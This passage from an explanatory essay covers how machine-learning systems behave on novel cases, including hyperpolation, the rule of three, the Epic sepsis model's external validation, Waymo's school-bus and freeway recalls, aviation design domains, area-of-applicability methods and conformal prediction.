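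To reduce the uncertainty, Cen and colleagues insert synonyms into the text at random, both in training and when the model answers. Each prediction then becomes an average over similar prompts, and they prove that under certain conditions this limits how far models can disagree. Less disagreement does not guarantee better answers, since replacing every prompt with the same random text would reduce the uncertainty to zero but make the model useless. They therefore also tested the quality of the generated text, which mostly improved.

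### Hyperpolation

Suppose every loan in the lender's records carried an interest rate of 5%, and it now wants to predict defaults at 7%. No weights that sum to 1 can produce a 7 from a column of 5s, even if some of them are negative. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives this kind of case its own name. His definitions cover every new case:

- **Interpolation:** some set of weights that sum to 1 gives the new case, and none of them is negative.
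- **Extrapolation:** weights that sum to 1 give the new case, but only if at least one is negative.
- **Hyperpolation:** no weights that sum to 1 give the new case.

The applicant at (40, 60), with weights of 0.75, −0.5 and 0.75, was a case of extrapolation. The cow on the beach is a case of hyperpolation, at least if cow and grass are the only two features. Each training photograph contains both, (1, 1), or neither, (0, 0), so every weighted sum of them has two equal numbers and cannot be (1, 0), a cow without grass.

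Ord shows that it is sometimes possible to make a reasonable guess at a whole surface from one slice. His example is the curve cos(√(x² + 400)), in which the number 400 looks arbitrary. But the curve is also the slice at y = −20 through the surface cos(√(x² + y²)), which is shaped like circular ripples on water. The formula for the surface is simpler than the formula for the slice, which is a reason to prefer this surface to the infinitely many others that contain the same curve. Interpolation and extrapolation also need a preference for simple or smooth answers, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points.

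A lender has no such formula. The simplest option Ord mentions is to assume that the new dimension makes no difference, which here means predicting the same risk at 7% as at 5%. That prediction is probably too low, since higher payments are harder to meet.

A very small change in the data can turn hyperpolation into extrapolation. A single past loan at 5.1% would make the prediction at 7% an extrapolation, but would provide almost no evidence about loans at 7%.

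The classification also depends on how developers represent the data. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on even numbers to return its input. The network succeeded on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this looks like a failure to interpolate. In binary, however, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. If the network receives numbers in binary, the last digit never varies in its training data, so it has to hyperpolate to handle odd numbers.

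### Three hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on cases that are familiar in one respect and new in another.

| Definition | Income of $75,000, in a gap between $50,000 and $100,000 | Hispanic patient aged 50, when those in the data are 30 to 40 | Familiar income and debt, after the risk has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Ord's three kinds | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
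| Support | Depends on whether such cases can occur | Depends on whether such cases can occur | Inside |
| Distance to nearest training case | $25,000 | Depends on the units | Zero or small |
| Disagreement between models | Depends on the class of models | Depends on the class of models | Zero or small |

In the first case, the lender has made loans to people who earn less than $50,000 or more than $100,000, and to nobody in between. The hull includes this gap. The support includes it if such borrowers are missing from the sample by chance, and excludes it if the lender never serves them. The loan records alone may not show which is true. Straight lines that agree on both sides of the gap also agree within it. Two curves that agree on both sides could differ by up to 25 percentage points in the middle, even if each can change by at most half a percentage point per $1,000.

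For the patient aged 50, the nearest training case may be a Hispanic patient aged 40 or a patient of another ethnicity aged 50. Which is nearer depends on how many years of age the developer treats as equal to a difference in ethnicity. If the developer assumes that age has the same effect in every ethnic group, models that agree on the training data must also agree on this patient, but they can disagree if the effect may differ between groups. If every feature is yes-or-no, every new combination lies outside the hull, because no corner of a cube is an average of the other corners.

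The third case is concept drift. Interest rates have risen, so an applicant with a familiar income and debt is now a higher risk. Every definition classifies the applicant as familiar, because the definitions measure how new an input is and can't detect a change that affects only the correct answer. All the models that fit the old data may agree on the same wrong answer.

The lender could also record the prevailing interest rate as a feature. If the rate never varied in the old data, the same applicant would then require hyperpolation. King and Zeng point out that their test depends on the features a researcher chooses, and here that choice determines whether the case counts as new.

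## Performance on common and on novel cases

Suppose a system decides 99.5% of common cases correctly but only 60% of novel ones, and 1% of cases are novel. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 60%, or 99.1%. If it got every novel case wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 98.5%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would probably approve the system either way, although novel cases account for 45% of its mistakes even when it gets 60% of them right.

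Developers therefore have to score novel cases separately, whichever definition of "novel" they adopt. They may have very few to score.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a driverless car passes 300 sets of roadworks in tests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives

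p ≈ 3/n

If the car handles 300 sets of roadworks without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails at no more than about 1% of roadworks. This limit is much tighter than the margin of nearly 8 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, because the rule uses the fact that no failures occurred. But a car that drives through ten sets of roadworks a day could still fail about once every ten days.

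Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If roadworks make up 1% of the situations in ordinary driving data, the developers would have to collect about 3 million situations to get 30,000 with roadworks. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The estimate of 275 million test miles for driverless cars, mentioned earlier, comes from the same rule. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the US, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million.

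Like Hoeffding's inequality, the rule requires independent trials that resemble later use. It also assumes that the system stays the same during testing, so a developer who changes the software halfway through cannot simply combine the trials from before and after the change.

### What different models do beyond their data

Developers who have no novel cases to test can still predict something about a model's behaviour from its type. Suppose three models learn the relation y = x² from examples with x between −2 and 2. The table shows roughly what each would predict outside that range.

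| x | True value | Decision tree | ReLU network | Fitted quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (edge of the data) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 36 | 100 |

A decision tree sorts cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of each group, so its predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, as those of Shen and Meinshausen's random forest did.

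A ReLU network is the most familiar kind of neural network. Each of its units outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is made of straight pieces joined at bends. Because the number of bends is finite, the network continues in a straight line beyond the last one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021) that certain wide networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this often happened soon after the edge of the training data. The table assumes that the line has the slope of the true curve at x = 2, but the actual slope depends on where training happened to put the last bend. This is why the network in Shen and Meinshausen's experiment looked arbitrary outside its training range.

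The quadratic formula is exact only because someone chose the correct form. If the true relation levelled off at x = 2, the tree would be right and the formula badly wrong.

Another approach is to learn how one situation changes into another. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, describe a cannon whose recorded shots have launch speeds from 30 to 60 and whose target requires 65. Without air resistance, a shot at 65 travels 17% further than one at 60. A standard model's predictions level off at the edge of its data, so the shot falls short. Their method starts from the recorded path at 60 and applies the effect of adding 5, which it has learned by comparing pairs of recorded shots. This works only if the new task relates to the old ones in the same way that some old ones relate to each other. Ousherovitch and Wang state that the method cannot handle arbitrary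 new tasks.

A model can take the relation between inputs and outcomes from theory instead of learning it from data. In a 2025 study of how people choose between risky options, Andrews and colleagues found that flexible algorithms fitted slightly better within a familiar domain, but economic models transferred more reliably to other domains. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) cites this result and tests a similar question using physics.

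### Scores inside and outside the hull

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, tested how much accuracy three standard models lose outside the convex hull of their training data, using 109 public datasets of 47 to 44,819 cases each. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds.

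| Model | Training cases | Test cases inside the hull | Test cases outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (like the lender's three-number formula) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine (draws a curved boundary between groups) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three models did worse outside the hull, by 0.04 to 0.09. But the random forest did as well outside the hull as logistic regression did inside it, so the choice of model mattered about as much as whether the case was inside the hull. The flat predictions of trees did little harm here, perhaps because yes-or-no answers often stay the same a short way beyond the data.

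These differences probably understate how much performance drops on cases that are new in a stronger sense, because Barbiero and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the cases outside the hull came from the same source as those inside it. The two averages may also come partly from different datasets, because datasets with very many features have almost no test cases inside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues also tried to predict the models' scores from characteristics of the datasets, such as how strongly the features were correlated. Their predictions were fairly good inside the hull and much less good outside it. A developer can therefore expect a model's score outside the hull to be both lower and harder to predict.

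### A good forecast that gives the wrong policy

A model can also fail on a new question even when its inputs are familiar. Kasahara and colleagues studied how much fuel cargo ships burn, using ship-tracking data and reports to the European Union for 2019 to 2021. They had 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as grain and ore, and 1,036 for container ships.

The standard engineering calculation overestimated fuel use in the 2021 test data by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships. Machine-learning models were more accurate on this usual test, predicting fuel use to within a few percent.

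But regulators also want to know how much fuel ships would save by slowing down. In the engineering calculation, engine power rises with the cube of speed. A ship that goes 10% slower needs 27% less power but takes 11% longer to cover the same distance, so it burns about 19% less fuel. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no change.

Different predictions of fuel savings can reverse the decision to slow a ship down. Suppose a voyage's fuel and carbon cost $100,000, and the delay from sailing 10% slower costs $12,000. Slowing down gains $7,000 if it cuts fuel use by 19%, but loses $10,000 if it cuts fuel use by only 2%. Kasahara and colleagues found the same reversal in their cost-benefit calculation for bulk carriers, where slowing down was worthwhile under the models that followed the engineering response but not under the pure machine-learning models.

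Extrapolation explains only a modest part of the failure. The training data included ships sailing at many speeds, and Kasahara and colleagues could not fully explain the flat response by extrapolation or measurement error. The fault resembles the pneumonia model's, because predicting fuel use for ships as they normally sail is a different task from predicting how it would respond if someone changed their speed.

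One remedy combined the engineering formula, which determined the response to speed, with a machine-learned correction, which adjusted the overall level. The correction received no information about speed, so it could not flatten the response. Two simpler models did best on both tests: the engineering calculation multiplied by a correction factor, and a regression that kept the engineering equation and fixed the engine load at which efficiency peaks.

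The cube law is a benchmark, not an observation of what ships would do. When the researchers added a correction for waves, their best regression predicted only about a third as much saving from slowing down. The machine-learning models may therefore be less wrong than they look, but their accurate totals are no reason to trust their predictions about slowing down.

### What a guarantee of extrapolation needs

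General theories of distribution shift usually bound the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. More training data does not reduce this penalty. If each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 + δ in use, the distance is roughly δ√d. With 100 inputs and a range 10% wider, the distance is about 1, the full width of any one input's training range.

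Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that a model can do much better under stronger assumptions. The true relation must be holomorphic, that is, so smooth that its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour elsewhere. When there are very many inputs, the relation must also be smoother in each successive input, so that later inputs matter less. The new cases must lie within a region whose size depends on that smoothness.

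If every input's range becomes ω times as wide, one of their conditions is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B is larger for less smooth relations, ε is a fixed allowance, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the error falls as data are added. With p = 1/2, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. The bracket is then about 2.8 if each range is widened by 10% and about 16.9 if each is widened by 50%, so the 50% extension requires B to be six times smaller than the 10% extension does.

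Many relations in physics and engineering satisfy such conditions. In the researchers' experiments, models of aircraft-wing weight and fluid flow kept improving outside their training range as data were added, though more slowly than inside it. Rules with a sudden jump do not satisfy the conditions. Examples include the law that requires a driver to stop when a school bus extends its stop arm and a lending rule with a fixed income limit.

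### Do language models only interpolate?

Critics often say that language models only interpolate, usually meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training text and fail when a task requires anything else. Cen and colleagues define interpolation differently, and by their definition the claim that language models only interpolate is false.

Controlled tests of this claim change one thing in a familiar task. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems. In a problem about counting kiwis picked over three days, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the small model Phi-3-mini and by 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Both models are now long out of date, but the more capable one lost less accuracy, which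 suggests that this weakness was not a fixed property of language models.

Ousherovitch and Wang summarise newer work on three other changes: values outside the training range, longer problems, and familiar operations in new combinations. Models still perform poorly on all three. For example, a model that accurately predicts the paths of planets often fails to apply the same laws of motion to a different physics problem. Longer and recombined problems become easier when the model works through them one explicit step at a time, since each step can be familiar even when the whole problem is new.

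A low score on long problems does not by itself show that a model has failed to learn the rule. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step problem without error only 37% of the time. People who know how to add also make mistakes when the column of figures is long enough.

In 2026, AI systems also solved problems whose solutions could not have been in their training text. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*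 (2026). This result contradicted a standard assumption in the literature, on which many results in computer science had relied.

Language models can solve problems that nobody has solved before. A critic could reply that these proofs still combine existing ideas, and some of the year's results do. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, reports that AI-assisted searches for unusual elliptic curves broke records with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. But most human mathematics also combines existing ideas, and the critic's claim can't be tested unless the critic says in advance which result would require something more.

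### Answers that nobody can check at once

A system can solve an open problem without being reliable on ordinary cases. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can find the correct proofs and discard the other attempts. Without the checker, someone who accepted one attempt at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

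Real searches can be very large. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Credit for the method is disputed. A checker lets developers ignore any number of bad attempts, but it does not explain where good ones come from, since a system that could only copy old proofs would never find a new one.

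The lender has no equivalent. It makes one decision for each applicant and waits two years to learn the outcome, if it ever does. Making 10,000 predictions for the same applicant would not help, because the lender could not tell which was right.

A program can check parts of such decisions, such as whether a loan complies with the written policy or a prescription is below the maximum dose. The check guarantees only the condition that someone wrote down. Mathematicians face this problem too, since a formal proof is useful only if its formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. But that statement is usually far shorter than a full account of what makes a good loan.

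Success with proofs is therefore good evidence that AI can find solutions to new problems, but weak evidence of how often its unchecked decisions are right. Estimating that requires outcomes from the same kind of work as those decisions.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Hospitals learned this with an older, much simpler kind of model. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient's life. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high.

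*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured how often a patient with sepsis received a higher score than a patient without it, where 50% is chance. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the figure at Michigan was 63%. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

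The change of hospital may not be the only reason for the gap, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. But when Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) used a single definition at nine hospitals in one network, performance still varied from 55% to 73%. A good result at one of these hospitals would have been a poor guide to performance at another.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the model's accuracy over different periods of the hospital stay. Using predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, it was 53%, little better than chance. The model seems to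 have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a model can score well on past records without warning doctors any earlier.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, as the health news site STAT reported at the time. The results above are for the original version and do not show how well the revised one works.

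### Waymo's average and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But during that period and the months that followed, its cars repeatedly mishandled several uncommon situations.

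US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation that October and describes the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

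In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the feature sometimes made a car waiting for a school bus drive on, because the software classified the car as being in the bus's way. There were no known cases before the release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

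The report does not identify the changed prediction method as machine-learned, so the case is evidence about the whole system rather than about learning specifically. The case shows how two reasonable aims, staying stopped for children and keeping out of a bus's way, can conflict in a situation rare in ordinary driving.

Waymo's cars received about one school-bus citation for every 1.2 million miles, which makes the problem look very small. This rate is based on citations from a period of about seven weeks, when the cars were driving roughly 2 million miles a week. The number of violations per stopped school bus would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the citations and mileage.

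Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November after the software updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. By late January the district had recorded 23 violations in all, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

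At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

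In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a car can break the law without being cited, and the rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

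Waymo cars also drove into closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Here too, the report does not specify whether the parts at fault were learned.

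Waymo took its cars off freeways, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began updating their software on June 16. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25. But Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

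On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for that fault on November 6.

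These recalls are consistent with the figure of 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they could not have changed an average based on injuries. The same is true of the 12 school-bus citations. But the risk to construction workers and schoolchildren depends on how the cars behave near them, and good driving on ordinary streets does not reduce it. A low average also does not rule out serious events. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is investigating. Some collisions of this kind may be unavoidable for any driver, so it would be wrong to count this one as a failure before the investigation ends.

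The 270 million miles are close to the 275 million that the rule of three gives for fatal crashes, but the rule applies only when the system stays the same and its record includes no deaths. Waymo changed its software many times over that distance, and one of those changes introduced the school-bus fault. At the end of November 2026, Waymo still had no software fix for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

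## Stating and detecting where a validation result holds

A test score describes performance over a particular range of cases, which is why Waymo's crash average gave little information about closed freeway lanes. The same model can score very differently over different ranges. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. A test on randomly chosen samples suggested that the map explained 46% of the variation in nematode numbers. A test on samples well away from the training samples put this at 19%. Someone using the map close to the sampled places needs a different figure from someone using it on another continent.

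Developers can limit a validation score to the cases where it holds by writing down the conditions in advance, or by having a program check each new case against the training data. With written conditions, developers know what to test before anyone uses the system. A program can also catch unusual cases that nobody thought to exclude.

### Written limits in aviation

An operational design domain is the written set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For a driverless car, it might list road types, speeds, weather and light. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how such a list should govern a learned component's data and tests.

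EASA asks for one list of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. If a camera helps a pilot land, the detailed list might add image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than the aircraft's, because the aircraft can fly in weather that is too poor for the camera. One range may also depend on another. For instance, the camera might be usable up to 5 km from the runway in clear air but only 2 km in haze.

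Aircraft makers already record operating conditions, but less formally than EASA thinks learned systems require. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offered what they call a first rigorous account of operational design domains for learned systems in aviation, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

The list matters because of what EASA calls learning assurance. This is the planned work that shows, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. The company seeking approval must collect training, validation and test data that fit the operational design domain. The data must be complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning roughly that conditions occur in them as often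 as they do in use.

These two requirements can conflict. Suppose snow on the runway, low sun and a dirty lens each occur independently in 1% of landings. All three then occur together in one landing in a million. A random sample of a million landings would be representative but would have a 37% chance of containing no such landing. EASA lets developers fill gaps with altered or synthetic images, but these make rare conditions more common in the data than in real flights.

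Testing every combination separately is rarely practical. A domain with six parameters, each divided into five intervals, has 15,625 combinations. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about 300 trials without a failure, or 4.7 million in all. In practice, developers have to assume that the system behaves similarly in neighbouring combinations, and the written domain does not show whether that is true.

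*MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reports on a two-year project for EASA that tested methods for judging whether data are complete and representative. The test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. The report recommends using the written domain to decide which data to collect first, and then the trained model's weaknesses to decide which data to add. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

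The concept paper is guidance, and formal rules are still in preparation. EASA's first proposal for them, dated November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026), sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

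Chemistry has had a similar rule for much longer. Regulators sometimes use models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. In 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed that a model used this way should have a defined domain of applicability. For example, regulators should not use a model fitted only to alcohols to decide whether a pesticide is safe.

### The area of applicability

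Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, applied this idea to maps. Ecologists often train a model on measurements from a few places and use it to predict values for a whole region. Meyer and Pebesma's method marks the area of applicability, where the model had similar cases to learn from and where its cross-validation error should hold on average. The method has five steps and can also be used for data other than maps:

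1. Put all the features on the same scale by subtracting each one's training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance to the model. One measure of importance is how much the error grows when someone shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the distance d from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
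5. Calculate the same index for each training case, using the nearest training case from a different part of the cross-validation split. The largest of these values, leaving out outliers, is the threshold.

A new case is inside the area if its index does not exceed the threshold. The reasoning is that cross-validation measured the model's error on cases up to that distance from the data it was fitted to, so the measured error should also apply to new cases no further away. An outlier here is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) above the 75th percentile.

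Suppose the lender has four past borrowers, one for each combination of an income of $40,000 or $80,000 and a debt of $10,000 or $30,000. The standard deviations are $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt. If income has an importance of 1.5 and debt has 2, then $20,000 of income counts as 1.5 units of distance and $10,000 of debt as 2 units. The six distances between pairs of borrowers are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and their average is 4. If cross-validation leaves out one borrower at a time, the nearest remaining borrower is always 3 units away. Dividing 3 by the average of 4 gives a threshold of 0.75.

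An applicant who earns $80,000 and owes $40,000 is 2 units from the nearest borrower. Their index is 0.5, so they are inside the area, although outside the convex hull. An applicant who earns $80,000 and owes $60,000 is 6 units away and has an index of 1.5, so they are outside the area.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated maps, where they knew the true value everywhere. In one example from an earlier version of the paper (Meyer and Pebesma 2020), which used a slightly different threshold, they trained a random forest on data from 50 places in Europe to predict a quantity between 0 and 1. The typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index tracked the true error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Disagreement among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a different pattern from the true error.

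A tutorial by one of the method's developers gives a less flattering example. Meyer (2026), in *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, simulated 75 samples in 15 tight clusters and estimated the error in two ways:

| How cross-validation split the samples | Estimated error | True error inside the area | True error outside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 921 | 1,365 | 3,960 |
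| By cluster | 2,495 | 3,309 | 10,855 |

With the random split, most held-out samples had a near-identical neighbour in the training data. That lowered the error estimate but also the threshold, so the estimate applied only to a small area. Inside the areas, the true errors were 48% and 33% higher than estimated, although Meyer describes the agreement as good. The method was much better at identifying where the estimates were far too low, since errors outside the areas were more than four times as high as estimated.

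Linnenbrink and colleagues examined whether better cross-validation could make such a boundary unnecessary. They simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon, using 28 features and four ways of placing the training samples, and repeated each simulation 100 times. Their preferred method, an adaptive form of cross-validation, splits the data so that the samples left out are about as far from the training samples as the places where people will use the model. This gave reliable error estimates in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the model had to predict for a completely new region, and even the adaptive estimate was too optimistic because no split of the existing samples could reproduce conditions that none of them contained. Counting only predictions inside the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

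The index has several weaknesses. A high value means that the error is unknown, not that it is large, because a model may happen to be right far from its training data. The index also depends on how developers express the features. For example, replacing income with its logarithm would change the distances but leave a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged. A single odd training case is enough to make nearby cases look familiar, so Meyer's software can also count the training cases within the threshold distance.

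The importance weights can also hide novelty. In Meyer's first example in the tutorial, two of the six climate features had a weight of zero, although the formula that generated the true values used both. They probably had little effect on those values, so ignoring them did little harm. But if a feature barely varies in the training data, a model may give it no importance even though it matters greatly elsewhere. The index would then leave out the feature that makes the new cases different.

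### Out-of-distribution detection

Distances between features work reasonably well for tables, but distances between pixels are a poor guide to whether two photographs are alike. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging cases that are unlikely to come from the training distribution. For photographs and text, a detector usually calculates a novelty score from a network's learned features or its confidence in its answer.

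Confidence can be badly misleading. The lender's formula from the first section gives someone who earns $400,000 and owes $10,000 a default probability of about 0.0002%. If no past borrower earned more than $150,000, this near-certainty comes entirely from applying the formula beyond the data, and a detector that accepts confident predictions would accept this one.

Developers can guarantee a limit on how often a novelty detector raises false alarms. Suppose they calculate novelty scores for 999 familiar cases kept out of training, and set the threshold at the 950th lowest score. A new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, so the detector flags no more than 5% of familiar cases on average.

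No similar guarantee covers the share of novel cases that the detector catches, because that depends on what the novel cases are like. The detector accepts 95% of familiar cases, and it will also accept any novel case with a similar score. Developers can measure the catch rate only for the kinds of novelty they test. A detector that rejects X-rays of hands as unsuitable for a chest model may still accept chest X-rays from a new machine that the model misreads. A detector that relies on a network's learned features can also use the same shortcuts as the network, as in the earlier example of the empty meadow.

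### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument to put a margin around each prediction. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay. It takes 999 past patients whose data weren't used in training, calculates how far off each prediction was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is 3 days, the hospital puts a margin of 3 days on either side of each new prediction, so a prediction of 5 days becomes a range of 2 to 8 days.

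At least 90% of such ranges will contain the true length of stay, on average over repeated use. The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor model produces wider ranges. But the new patient and the 999 past patients must be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent patients from one unchanging source meet this condition.

The 90% is an average over all patients. The ranges could contain the true length of stay for 94% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, but only 54% of the remaining patients. Developers can calculate a separate margin for each group they know about if that group has enough past patients.

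The guarantee also stops holding when the data source changes. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and are typically twice as large at a new hospital. Ranges meant to contain 90% of the true values will then contain only about 59%. The margin is still 3 days, so the output doesn't show that coverage has fallen.

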